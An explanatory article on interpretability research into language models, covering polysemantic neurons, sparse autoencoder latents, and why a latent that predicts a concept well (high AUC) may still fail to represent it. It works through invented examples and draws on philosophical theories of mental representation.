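# Polysemantic and uninterpretable features that predict a concept without representing it cleanly

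## How researchers find the unit that best predicts a concept

Researchers who study the inner workings of language models often take a concept that people can name, such as harmful intent, ungrammatical text or mentions of Italy, and look for the single internal unit whose activity best separates text with the concept from text without it. They can then use that unit as a detector, or change its value to see whether the model behaves differently. But a unit can predict a concept well without representing it cleanly. It may also fire on unrelated material such as computer code, or it may track something that merely accompanies the concept in the examples used in the search. How this happens depends on what the units are and how the search picks one.

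### Neurons and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes a list of numbers called an activation vector, often a few thousand entries long. The entries in the middle of a layer's feed-forward block are called neurons, and early researchers hoped that each neuron would stand for one thing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal case as a neuron that is strongly active on the word "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things when someone changes its value. Such a neuron is called monosemantic, which means that it fires for only one meaning.

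Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they fire on two or more unrelated kinds of input. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a very small language model, with a single layer and 512 neurons. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page) and Korean text. Researchers who see that this neuron is active learn little about what the model is processing.

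The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. This assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are almost at right angles. Suppose two neurons have to store three concepts, with A in the direction (1, 0), B in (0, 1) and C in (0.7, 0.7). If only one concept is present at a time, the two activations together identify it. Neither is enough alone, because the first neuron fires on both A and C and the second on both B and C. The scheme fails when A and B are both present at strength 0.7, because the activations are then the same as for C. Superposition is therefore worthwhile only if concepts are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs.

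Superposition remains a hypothesis for large models, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Bricken and colleagues give a simple example in which a neuron becomes polysemantic without superposition. Four equally common situations, A to D, each have a different correct next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the average loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron predicts better, so training will favour it.

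### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts lie along directions that do not line up with neurons, the thing to look for is the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that learns a large dictionary of them from the model's activations. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent, and the number of entries is the dictionary's width. In the notation of Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, slightly simplified, the encoder computes how active latent *i* is on an activation vector *x*:

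$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

The weights $w_i$ pick out what the latent responds to, and the bias $b_i$ sets how strong the match must be before the latent fires at all. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector as a weighted sum of directions $d_i$, one for each of the $F$ latents, plus a constant:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small on average over a great many tokens:

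$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\, \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert \,\right]$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises activity, so that the SAE learns to reconstruct each vector from few latents. The second term includes the length of $d_i$ because the SAE could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to compensate, which would leave the output unchanged. The loss uses the sum of activities as a substitute for the number of active latents, whose average per token researchers call L0. That number changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for training.

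L0 is the number of latents available for describing any one token. A low value forces short descriptions and makes them less accurate. Width limits how many different directions the dictionary can hold, and Templeton and colleagues found that dictionaries had to be larger to include latents for rarer concepts. Their three SAEs, trained on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, had about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, with fewer than 300 active on the average token. Some later designs fix the number of active latents. The SAE in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) keeps the 64 most active of its 512,000 latents and sets the others to zero.

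Latents are generally easier to interpret than neurons. In a study by Bricken and colleagues, an annotator scored 162 units without knowing which were latents and which were neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a guess about it, while the median latent scored 12 on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The sample was small, though, and the annotator had co-written the study. The loss used to train latents also rewards accurate reconstructions that use few latents, with no reference to human concepts, and a latent can contribute to those reconstructions while still firing on several unrelated things.

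### The search for "the latent for X"

Because nobody tells the SAE which concepts to find, researchers have to match latents to concepts afterwards. They begin with a contrast set, a collection of labelled examples with and without the concept. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, assembled 113 of these, on questions as different as whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room" and whether an athlete plays basketball. They ran each example through the model, passed the activation vector of the last token through the SAE, and ranked the latents by the gap between the two class averages:

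$$\left|\; \frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{j \in T_1} f_i(x_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{j \in T_0} f_i(x_j) \;\right|$$

$T_1$ is the set of examples with the concept, and $T_0$ is the set without it. The absolute value ignores the sign, so a latent that fires on examples in $T_0$ can also score highest. For example, in a task about whether a historical figure was male, the best latent's description was "references to female individuals".

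Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, compared how latents activate on reasoning text and on ordinary text. They took each latent's highest activation in each passage, which reduces the effect of passage length. They then divided the difference between the averages for the two kinds of text by the spread of the values (Cohen's *d*) and kept the 100 top-scoring latents as candidates.

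Researchers can also find the best latent by training a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations. A dense probe can use the whole activation vector, while a *k*-sparse probe can use only *k* latents. When *k* = 1, the probe essentially sets a cut-off on one latent, so finding the best probe also finds the best latent. For the concept "begins with a given letter", *A is for Absorption* (2024) also describes training a dense probe and choosing the latent whose encoder direction is closest to the probe's direction. This method and the *k* = 1 probe gave nearly identical results. Their agreement supports the ranking, but all these methods rely on the same labels, so errors in the labels would affect all of them.

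Researchers then score the leading shortlisted latents on examples not used in the selection, most often by AUC. They read the texts that activate the highest-scoring latent most strongly and name it based on what they find. For each latent they discuss, Templeton and colleagues show passages from the top 20, and for one latent nearly every passage mentions the Golden Gate Bridge.

### The scores on a small example

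Take the concept "mentions Italy" and eight invented lines of text, with the highest activation that some latent reaches in each.

| Text | Mentions Italy? | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Italy won the final. | yes | 6 |
| The train to Rome was late. | yes | 5 |
| She grew up in Naples. | yes | 4 |
| They rented a villa in Tuscany. | yes | 0 |
| Add the pasta to boiling water. | no | 2 |
| import numpy as np | no | 1 |
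| Norway won the final. | no | 0 |
| The train to Leeds was late. | no | 0 |

The average is 3.75 on the lines about Italy and 0.75 on the others, so the difference in means is 3.0 and Cohen's *d* is about 1.5.

AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with a tie counting as half. The four positives and four negatives here make sixteen pairs. The first three positives score higher than all four negatives, which gives twelve points. The Tuscany line scores lower than the pasta and code examples and ties with the other two negatives, which adds two half points. The AUC is therefore 13/16, or about 0.81, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

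Precision is the share of a latent's firings that are on the concept. The latent fires on five lines, three of which mention Italy, so its precision is 0.6. Recall is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the latent fires, which here is three of four, or 0.75. Both depend on the cut-off for counting a latent as firing. A cut-off of 3 excludes the pasta and code lines, raising precision to 1 and leaving recall unchanged. AUC doesn't change because it doesn't use a cut-off. The same effect appears in real data. In the model of Bricken and colleagues, Arabic script accounted for 0.13% of training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which one latent was active. That share ranged from 25% where the latent was barely active to 98% where it was most active.

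With tens of thousands of latents, nobody can read the texts for each, so researchers use a language model. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes this automated interpretation in three steps. First, a language model receives texts on which the latent fires and writes a description, which here might be "Italy and Italian cities". Next, a model uses only that description to predict the latent's activation on new texts. Finally, researchers score the description by the correlation between the predicted and actual values. If the predictions for four new lines were 5, 5, 0 and 0 and the true values were 6, 3, 0 and 1, the score would be 0.87. Real scores are often much lower. Among the first five latents in one of the paper's dictionaries, the one described as "legal terms and court case references" scored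 0.19.

### A winner every time

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) point out in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that these methods are observational, meaning they record which latents vary together with a label on existing text. A ranking always has a top entry, so the search will return whichever latent happens to separate the two groups best, even if no latent represents the concept.

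The latent that best predicts a concept in a sample may owe part of its score to chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, notes that with 32,000 latents, hundreds may seem to correlate with a label such as positive sentiment by chance alone. By a rough calculation, if 32,000 latents produced independent random readings on 100 positive and 100 negative examples, the best of them would still reach an AUC of about 0.67. With 20 examples of each kind, it would reach about 0.86. Real latents are neither independent nor random, but choosing the best of them still tends to overstate its AUC. Testing the chosen latent on new data corrects this, because the AUC of a latent that scored well only by chance falls back towards 0.5.

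However, testing on fresh data from the same source does not expose a latent that tracks some other regularity in the contrast set. In one task, Kantamneni and colleagues looked for latents that predict whether a headline appeared during the Obama administration. The best latent reached an AUC of 0.782, but its automatic description was "strings of numbers, often with mathematical notations". If that description is even roughly right, the latent does not represent who was president.

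An SAE can also score well without having found the model's own directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with either the encoder or the decoder frozen at random values, or with the decoder directions kept close to a random starting point. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretation, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72. The mildest of the three restrictions leaves the directions a fair amount of room to change during training, so they aren't fully random in that case. Even so, the gaps are small for tests meant to distinguish meaningful dictionaries from arbitrary ones.

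The problem is clearest in neurons. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for Arabic script and another for Hebrew, then searched all 512 neurons for the one whose activity best matched each latent. Neuron 489 was the best match for both. It responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Arabic makes up a small fraction of what it fires on, and the neuron's correlation with the Hebrew latent is 0.1.

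## The difference between predicting a concept and representing it

Kantamneni and colleagues report a latent that predicts a concept its description doesn't mention. One of their tasks is to tell places in Italy from places elsewhere. Latent 50817, from an SAE with about 131,000 latents trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B, does this with an AUC of 0.989. But when the researchers had the language model GPT-4o describe the latent, it produced "names of researchers and scientific authors".

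They conclude that the description is wrong and that the latent does fire on Italian concepts. They may well be right, since automatic descriptions are often poor. But they report no test of latent 50817 on text outside the task, and at least two other explanations fit the same score.

The latent could be polysemantic, firing on Italian places and, for unrelated reasons, on lists of scientific authors. Or it could be a proxy latent, meaning one that consistently tracks something which accompanies the concept in the data. Italian place names tend to look Italian, for instance, and so do the names of many scientists. A latent for Italian-looking spelling would fire on Verona and also on Rossi, and the texts that activate it most could easily come from reference lists. The three candidates would behave as follows on some invented texts:

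| Text | Latent for Italy, wrongly described | Polysemantic latent | Proxy latent for Italian spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verona | fires | fires | fires |
| Leeds | silent | silent | silent |
| Müller, Schmidt and Weber, 2014 | silent | fires | silent |
| Italy has raised its pension age. | fires | fires | silent |

The three latents behave identically on place names like Verona and Leeds. AUC depends only on activations within the contrast set, so a contrast set of place names gives all three the same AUC, however many names it contains. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, points out that a probe's score depends on the dataset as well as the model. Testing whether latent 50817 is polysemantic would require running it on authors without Italian names, and ruling out spelling would require English sentences about Italy with no Italian-looking words.

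### Four conditions for representing a concept

Researchers who say that a latent represents a concept usually mean more than that it predicts the concept well. They can have up to four conditions in mind, and a latent can meet any three of them while failing the fourth.

One condition is precision on all text, meaning that the latent should fire only on the concept, even in kinds of text that the contrast set leaves out. A latent that fires on every mention of Italy and also on much computer code fails this condition, even if the model uses it when writing about Italy. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (Yan, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) defines monosemanticity by this condition.

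Representing a concept also requires recall. A latent that fires on every mention of Italy except those of Tuscany may be perfectly precise, and the model may use it, but it does not cover the whole concept. Recall also depends on how the concept is defined. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected the phrase "living room" in English prompts with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the prompts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the latent did not fire on the French phrase at all. The latent therefore has high recall only if the concept is defined as the English phrase rather than the room it refers to.

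The latent should also keep tracking the concept after researchers remove whatever usually accompanies it. For example, a latent that fires on question marks predicts the concept "is a question" with high precision and recall, because in ordinary text nearly all questions end in a question mark and few other sentences do. The model may well use this latent to predict that an answer comes next. But "What time does the train leave" is also a question, and the latent does not fire on it. Collecting more ordinary text exposes this failure only if some of the questions in it lack the mark. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) note the limiting case, in which two features always occur together in a body of text and nobody can disentangle them using that text alone.

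The remaining condition is that the model uses the latent. A latent might fire on every mention of Italy, however it is worded, and on nothing else, while no later computation in the model depends on it. This can happen because the SAE's loss doesn't measure whether the model uses what the SAE reconstructs.

Not everyone accepts all four conditions. Yan and colleagues define monosemanticity without regard to recall, so a neuron that fired on one mention of Italy in a thousand and on nothing else would count as monosemantic. Peng and colleagues are stricter and say that an SAE has recovered a feature's activations only if one of its latents, at some cut-off, has a high F1 score on a stated distribution of text. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low whenever either is low, and the Italy neuron would score about 0.002. Peng and colleagues treat the closeness of the latent's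 direction to the feature's direction as a separate question. A latent can have the right direction and still miss many cases, for example because its bias lets it fire only on strong matches.

Philosophers disagree about whether a system must use a state for that state to represent something. Informational theories hold that a state represents something by carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that such theories make probes directly relevant to representation, because a probe shows what information a model's activations carry. If representation only requires carrying information, a latent that predicts the concept well enough represents it, whether or not the model uses that latent.

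### How a precise latent becomes an imprecise one

Even without any dispute about definitions, the score on a contrast set can be a poor guide to precision on all text. The following figures are invented. Suppose that a concept, X, is present on 0.1% of the tokens in a corpus and that computer code makes up another 10%. A latent fires on 90% of the tokens with X, 5% of the code tokens and 0.05% of the rest. In a million tokens, this gives:

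| Kind of token | Number | Share on which the latent fires | Firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1,000 | 90% | 900 |
| Code | 100,000 | 5% | 5,000 |
| Everything else | 899,000 | 0.05% | about 450 |

A researcher who builds a balanced contrast set and leaves out code might take 1,000 tokens with X and 1,000 from "everything else". The latent fires on 900 of the former and, on average, half of one of the latter, so its precision is about 99.9%. To keep the AUC simple, treat the latent as either on or off. With ties counting as half, this gives

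$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + r - q}{2} = \frac{1 + 0.9 - 0.0005}{2} \approx 0.95$$

where $r$ is the latent's recall and $q$ is the share of negative examples on which it fires.

On the whole corpus the latent fires about 6,350 times, and only 900 of those firings are on X. Its precision is about 14%. The general formula, with $p$ for the share of tokens that have the concept, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,q}$$

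Two things changed between the contrast set and the corpus, because code came in and X became rare. Changing one at a time shows how much each contributes:

| Text | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced set, no code | 99.9% | 0.950 |
| Balanced set, negatives drawn from the whole corpus | 99.4% | 0.947 |
| Corpus with the code taken out | 67% | 0.950 |
| Whole corpus | 14% | 0.947 |

Adding code to the balanced set at its natural frequency barely affects the precision. Making X rare without adding code lowers the precision to 67%, and doing both lowers it to 14%. The latent is 18 times as likely to fire on a token with X as on a code token, but there are 100 times as many code tokens as tokens with X, so most of its firings are on code.

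AUC hardly changes in any of these cases, because it doesn't depend on the number of negatives in the corpus. If a researcher suspects a problem with code, adds some to the contrast set and finds that the AUC stays high, they have therefore learned very little about precision on ordinary text. To reach 90% precision on this corpus, the latent could fire on at most 100 of the 999,000 tokens without X, or about one in 10,000.

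A higher cut-off cannot help here, because this latent is either on or off. It would help if the latent fired more weakly on code than on X, as happened with the latent for Arabic script.

### "X", or "X or code"?

The 5,000 firings on code are errors only if the latent means X. If it means "X or code", they are correct. Philosophers have argued about a question of the same form since the 1980s, in trying to explain how a brain state can be about one thing and not another.

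The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes theories that begin with the idea that a mental state is about dogs because dogs cause it. Fred Dretske developed this idea in terms of information in 1981, but natural information leaves no room for error. If smoke in a forest means fire, there has to be a fire, whereas people often believe they see a dog when there isn't one. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* makes this point about Dretske's notion of information. A state carries the information that a dog is present only if a dog is present, so carrying information in this sense cannot be the same as representing.

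Jerry Fodor gave the difficulty its best-known form in 1984 and called it the disjunction problem. Suppose a person sees a fox from far away or in poor light, and it triggers the state that dogs normally trigger. We would naturally say that the person has mistaken the fox for a dog. But because foxes also cause the state, it could instead mean "dog or fox", in which case the person has made no mistake. A causal theory needs a principled reason for preferring "dog". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that any theory of representation has to deal with this problem, and discusses language models in light of it.

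For the invented latent, precision and recall do not supply the reason. They depend on the meaning that one proposes:

| Proposed meaning | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| X | 14% | 90% |
| X or code | 93% | 6% |
| X or the code tokens on which the latent fires | 93% | 98% |

The proposed meaning "X or code" has low recall because the latent does not fire on 95% of code. Narrowing "code" to the kinds of code that activate the latent raises recall, but the narrowing can continue until the proposed meaning is "whatever makes this latent fire", which has 100% precision and recall and explains nothing. High precision and recall are therefore evidence about meaning only when someone chose the concept before looking at the firings. Researchers who name a latent after reading the texts that activate it most need to test the name on other texts.

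Philosophers have tried several ways of excluding the unwanted causes. Some count only what causes the state under normal conditions, which excludes foxes in poor light. This does not exclude code, because code is a normal input that makes up a tenth of the corpus. Fodor objected that the approach is incomplete even where it seems to work, because the state might then mean "dog in good light" instead of "dog".

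Others, including Dretske, appeal to function. On these teleosemantic theories, a state means what it has the function of indicating, even when it fails, and it acquires that function through natural selection or learning. *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that such functions need not depend solely on biological evolution, so we can look for them in a language model's training. The latent's firings on code are misfires if training favoured its direction only for what it contributes on X, but code is part of its meaning if training also favoured what the direction contributes on code.

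This is harder to apply to an SAE because each latent results from two rounds of training. The model is trained to predict the next token, which shapes its activations, and the SAE is then trained to reconstruct those activations. A latent's firing on code may improve the reconstruction without serving any purpose in the model.

Fodor's own solution is, roughly, that foxes set off the state only because dogs do, and not the reverse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none of these solutions has won general agreement. Its *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* add that an unwanted cause need not involve a mistake. Someone who hears the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" may think of dogs without falsely believing that one is present. Similarly, a latent for X could fire on text that only brings X to mind.

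### Harding's criteria

The philosophical problem remains open, but Harding (2023) shows in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that experiments can make progress without a full solution. She takes three conditions for representation that philosophers of cognitive science widely endorse and describes a test for each. She applies them to the activation vectors that a model produces over a whole task, but they also apply to a single latent. She does not claim that the conditions are necessary and sufficient, since different theories will fill in the details differently.

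The information criterion requires the activations to carry information about the property. A probe that predicts the property well on new examples shows that they do. Behind this is a standard measure, mutual information:

$$I(Z; h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

$H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property $Z$ before seeing the activations $h$, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty after seeing them. The invented latent easily meets this criterion. Knowing whether it fired removes about 76% of the uncertainty about X on the balanced contrast set. On the whole corpus, where its precision is 14%, it still removes about 54%, because a firing makes X some 140 times as likely. But the latent also carries information about code. When it fires, the chance that the token is code rises from 10% to 79%. Harding allows the same activations to carry information about several properties, so the criterion does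 not favour "X" over "code". Latent 50817's AUC of 0.989 is evidence that it meets the information criterion, but is not evidence for or against its meeting the other two.

The use criterion requires the model to use this information in performing its task. To test it, researchers reduce the activations' information about the property, disturb information about other properties as little as possible, and check whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Harding discusses a model continuing the words "the man with the children". Suppose it gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If an intervention removes the information that the subject is singular, the two probabilities should move towards 50% each. If the model instead switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", its performance may be worse, but it still treats the subject as singular.

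The figures show only when the invented latent fires, so they don't establish whether it passes the test. Setting the latent to zero in the test would also remove information about both code and X, so a worse output might have nothing to do with X. One remedy Harding mentions is to run the experiment on inputs where the two properties are not entangled, which here could mean text that contains no code.

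The misrepresentation criterion requires that the activations could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property. Harding imagines a model that classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that the model treats "waltzes" as a verb, and changes the activations to indicate a noun. If the model then assigns a higher probability that the sentence is grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word.

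Taking X to be Italy, researchers can run the same kind of experiment on the firings in code by setting the latent to zero on the code tokens where it fires. If the model's predictions improve, perhaps because it no longer gives a little extra probability to "Rome" in the middle of a program, then the firings were misrepresentations and the latent means Italy. If the predictions get worse, the model was using the latent for code as well, which supports "Italy or code". If nothing changes, the model does not depend on the latent in code, and the firings there are little evidence of what the latent represents. The experiment gives the two readings different consequences, but it doesn't solve the philosophers' problem, because the result is relative to a task and a standard of good performance that the researcher has chosen.

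Misrepresentation is the most disputed of the three criteria. *Representation in large language models* (2025) has an information condition nearly identical to Harding's and conditions closely related to use, but omits misrepresentation. Harding included it because representation is supposed to explain a system's successes and misrepresentation its failures. The later paper replies that neither explains anything on its own, so criteria for detecting representations need not include misrepresentation.

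Harding accepts that it may be "genuinely indeterminate" which of two properties a model represents if they go together throughout the training data and no intervention can change the information about one without changing the information about the other. This affects the condition that a latent should still respond to its concept when the correlates are removed. Suppose a model was trained only on questions with question marks, and a researcher then wrote one without a question mark and found that the latent for questions did not activate. Some philosophers would call that a misrepresentation, while others would say that the latent was working properly in an environment for which training had not prepared it, and would not count this as an error.

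## Why a latent fires on several unrelated things

Researchers developed SAEs to remove polysemanticity by giving each concept a latent of its own. But a latent that mixes concepts sometimes lowers the training loss more than one that represents a single concept. Even a latent that lies exactly along one concept's direction can fire on another concept whose direction is not at right angles to it.

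### Too few latents

Suppose a model stores "Italy" in the direction (1, 0) and "pasta" in the direction (0, 1), each with strength 1, and an SAE has only one latent. Italy occurs alone on 30% of tokens, pasta alone on 5%, and both together on 10%. If the latent's direction is (1, 0), the SAE reconstructs Italy perfectly and misses pasta entirely, so the average squared error is 0.15. The best direction, ignoring the sparsity penalty and the biases, is about (0.94, 0.33), which lowers the error to 0.115. The tilted latent recovers some of the pasta when the two concepts occur together, and this outweighs the small errors it makes on Italy alone. But it also fires on pasta alone, about a third as strongly as on Italy alone.

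If the two concepts had never occurred together, (1, 0) would have been the best direction. A shortage of latents therefore tends to merge concepts that occur together.

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with only 25 latents on artificial activation vectors, which they built as random sums of 50 known directions. They expected the SAE to learn the 25 most common directions, since learning those would reduce the reconstruction error most. It came closest when L0, the average number of latents active at once, was about 7.6, which was also the average number of those 25 directions present at once. Even then, its latents contained parts of the rarer directions, which had no latents of their own. SAEs trained on language models have far more latents, but nobody knows how many concepts a language model stores, so even 131,000 latents may be too few.

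### The wrong L0

Latents can also mix concepts when the dictionary has one for every direction, because L0 limits how many of them can fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show this with two directions at right angles and two latents, only one of which may fire on any input. The first direction occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both occur together on 40%, and neither occurs on the remaining 20%. If each latent matches one direction, the SAE loses one of the two whenever both are present, and the average squared error is 0.4. Now let the first latent combine the two directions in the proportion 0.6 to 0.4. The error rises from 0 to 0.308 when the first direction is alone and falls from 1 to 0.077 when both are present, so the average is

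$$0.4 \times 0.308 + 0.4 \times 0.077 \approx 0.154$$

Training therefore favours the mixed latent. In an experiment with five directions, of which two were present on average, they set L0 to 1.8 and started the SAE from the correct solution, but it drifted away. The latents for four of the directions took on a component of the fifth, which was positive if the fifth tended to occur with each of those four directions and negative if it tended not to. In a language model, they suggest, the latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter. They saw no mixing when the directions were uncorrelated, although their proof, which leaves out the SAE's biases, requires only that the directions sometimes occur together.

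When the data had 50 directions, with 11 present on average, an SAE with an L0 of 5 mixed directions in every latent. Its average squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. Researchers commonly compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, and here they would have chosen the mixed SAE over the correct dictionary. An SAE with an L0 of 18 also mixed directions, though many of its latents were still correct. When L0 is too high, several latents can jointly reconstruct one direction, and the loss barely favours a solution in which each latent represents a single direction.

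Nobody knows the right L0 for a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from how similar the decoder directions are, because latents become more alike when the same direction is mixed into all of them. In SAEs with about 33,000 latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, the similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Sparse probes also worked best around that L0. Most publicly available SAEs they checked have an L0 below 100.

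This evidence is indirect, since there are no known directions to compare the latents with. For one layer of Gemma, the similarity hardly changed over a wide range of L0, and the authors trust their measure more for ruling out values that are too low than for finding the best one. There may not be a single best value, since some of Gemma's latents seemed purer at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed.

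### Directions that are not at right angles

Interference, the overlap between directions that are not at right angles, can make a latent fire on both Italy and computer code, even if the two never occur in the same text. A latent that fires on both Italy and pasta is easier to explain, because those often occur together.

Suppose a latent has encoder weights *w* = (1, 0), exactly the direction for Italy, and a bias of −1, so it fires only when *w* · *x* > 1. The model stores code in the direction (0.3, 0.954), about 73 degrees from Italy's.

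| Input | Activation vector *x* | *w* · *x* | Latent's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, strength 5 | (5, 0) | 5 | 4 |
| Italy, strength 1.5 | (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Code, strength 2 | (0.6, 1.9) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Code, strength 6 | (1.8, 5.7) | 1.8 | 0.8 |

The latent fires on strong code but not on weak code. It fires more on strong code than on a faint mention of Italy, so any cut-off low enough to keep the faint mention also keeps the strong code.

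Tilting the encoder can remove some of the interference, but not all of it. With *w* = (1, −0.314), the latent responds to Italy as before and no longer responds to code at any strength. But if the model also stores legal text in the direction (0.3, −0.954), the same tilt doubles the latent's response to legal text, from 0.3 to 0.6 per unit of strength. In a space of *n* dimensions, an encoder can cancel at most *n* − 1 independent directions and still respond to its own concept. Under superposition there are more concepts than dimensions, so some interference remains and the bias has to suppress it.

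Small overlaps can also add up. If five concepts each overlap with the latent by 0.1 and are each present at strength 3, each contributes only 0.3, but together they contribute 1.5, which is enough to make the latent fire. A reader might find nothing in common among the texts that activate it.

Interference makes a wrong L0 more harmful. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso let their five directions overlap slightly, the SAE with an L0 of 1.8 was too damaged to analyse. With an L0 of 1.9, they saw the same mixing as before, but with more noise.

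A latent can also fire on several concepts because of how they are arranged. If it fires on everything on one side of a flat boundary, it cannot isolate a concept that has others on every side. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with such latents, using clusters of points in two dimensions. The best single latent had an F1 of 0.405 for the surrounded cluster. Requiring seven latents to fire together raised the F1 to 0.887, even though each of the seven also fired on other clusters.

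*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) proposes instead that some polysemanticity is part of the model's computation. On this view, a unit that responds to both "late" and "party" may be computing something about the combination, such as "fashionable". Claflin added a component to an SAE to predict the SAE's errors from combinations of latents, and the error on new data fell by 23%. However, 95.5% of the correction came from the component's linear part, which a larger ordinary SAE might also have learned. The result comes from one model with three billion parameters, so the proposal remains a hypothesis.

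### One concept inside another, at three values of L0

Zhang and colleagues also examined how real latents differ as L0 rises. They used formal concept analysis, which treats each latent as the set of inputs it fires on and orders these sets by which ones contain others. The inputs were 168,964 tokens from Gemma 2 2B's vocabulary, and the concepts were their first letters.

The parent latent for each letter is the one whose encoder direction is closest to that of a probe for the letter. A child latent is any other latent with at least half of its firings on that letter, such as one for tokens that begin with "st". The table gives averages over the 26 letters for three SAEs with about 65,000 latents each.

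| | L0 = 40 | L0 = 160 | L0 = 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the parent fires when a child fires | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Precision of the parent for its letter | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Letters for which the parent fires on at least half of the tokens | 0.3 | 1.0 | 8.9 |

At an L0 of 40, a child latent often fires without its parent. This is absorption, in which specific latents fire in place of a general one. At an L0 of 160, the parent nearly always fires when a child does, so the children are nested inside it. At 640, the parent is polysemantic and fires on at least half of the tokens for each of about nine letters.

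The authors summarize the progression with the figures 0.41, 0.91 and 0.99, which measure only how often the parent fires when a child does. A latent that fired on every token would score 1, and so would a perfect latent for the letter. The evidence of polysemanticity is in the precision and the number of letters. Zhang and colleagues describe the same parent and child as changing form, but they compared three separately trained SAEs rather than following one pair of latents.

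At an L0 of 160, close to the 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate for this model, the parent's precision is still only 0.42. Setting L0 well therefore doesn't guarantee a precise latent for a concept that people have chosen. Precision is highest at an L0 of 40, where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso would expect the latents to be badly mixed. The two results need not conflict, because mixing concerns the latents' directions and precision concerns when they fire. In the example with two directions and two latents, the mixed latent has the wrong direction but perfect precision, because it fires exactly when the first direction is present.

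### Latents that fire on a large share of tokens

Some latents fire on more than a tenth of all tokens, and people often cannot tell what those tokens have in common. If such a latent scores highest in the search for a concept that is present on 0.1% of tokens, its precision on ordinary text cannot exceed 1%.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain why training allows these latents. Many newer SAEs penalize L0 directly, which equals the sum of all the latents' firing frequencies. The penalty therefore depends on the average frequency, not on how firing is distributed across latents. Suppose an SAE has 1,000 latents and an L0 of 10. Every latent could fire on 1% of tokens, or ten latents could fire on half of all tokens and the other 990 on about 0.5% each. The penalty is the same in both cases, so the SAE will learn very frequent latents if they reduce the reconstruction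 error. Much the same argument applies to SAEs that fix the number of active latents.

The DeepMind researchers added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency, to discourage frequent latents. In the example with 1,000 latents, the squares add up to 0.1 when all the latents fire equally often and to about 2.5 when ten of them fire on half of the tokens. In SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Gemma 2 9B, the term largely eliminated latents that fire on more than about 10% of tokens but made reconstruction slightly worse.

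The researchers were unsure whether this was an improvement. The SAE might have replaced each frequent latent with several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret. It might also have lost latents that represent something real.

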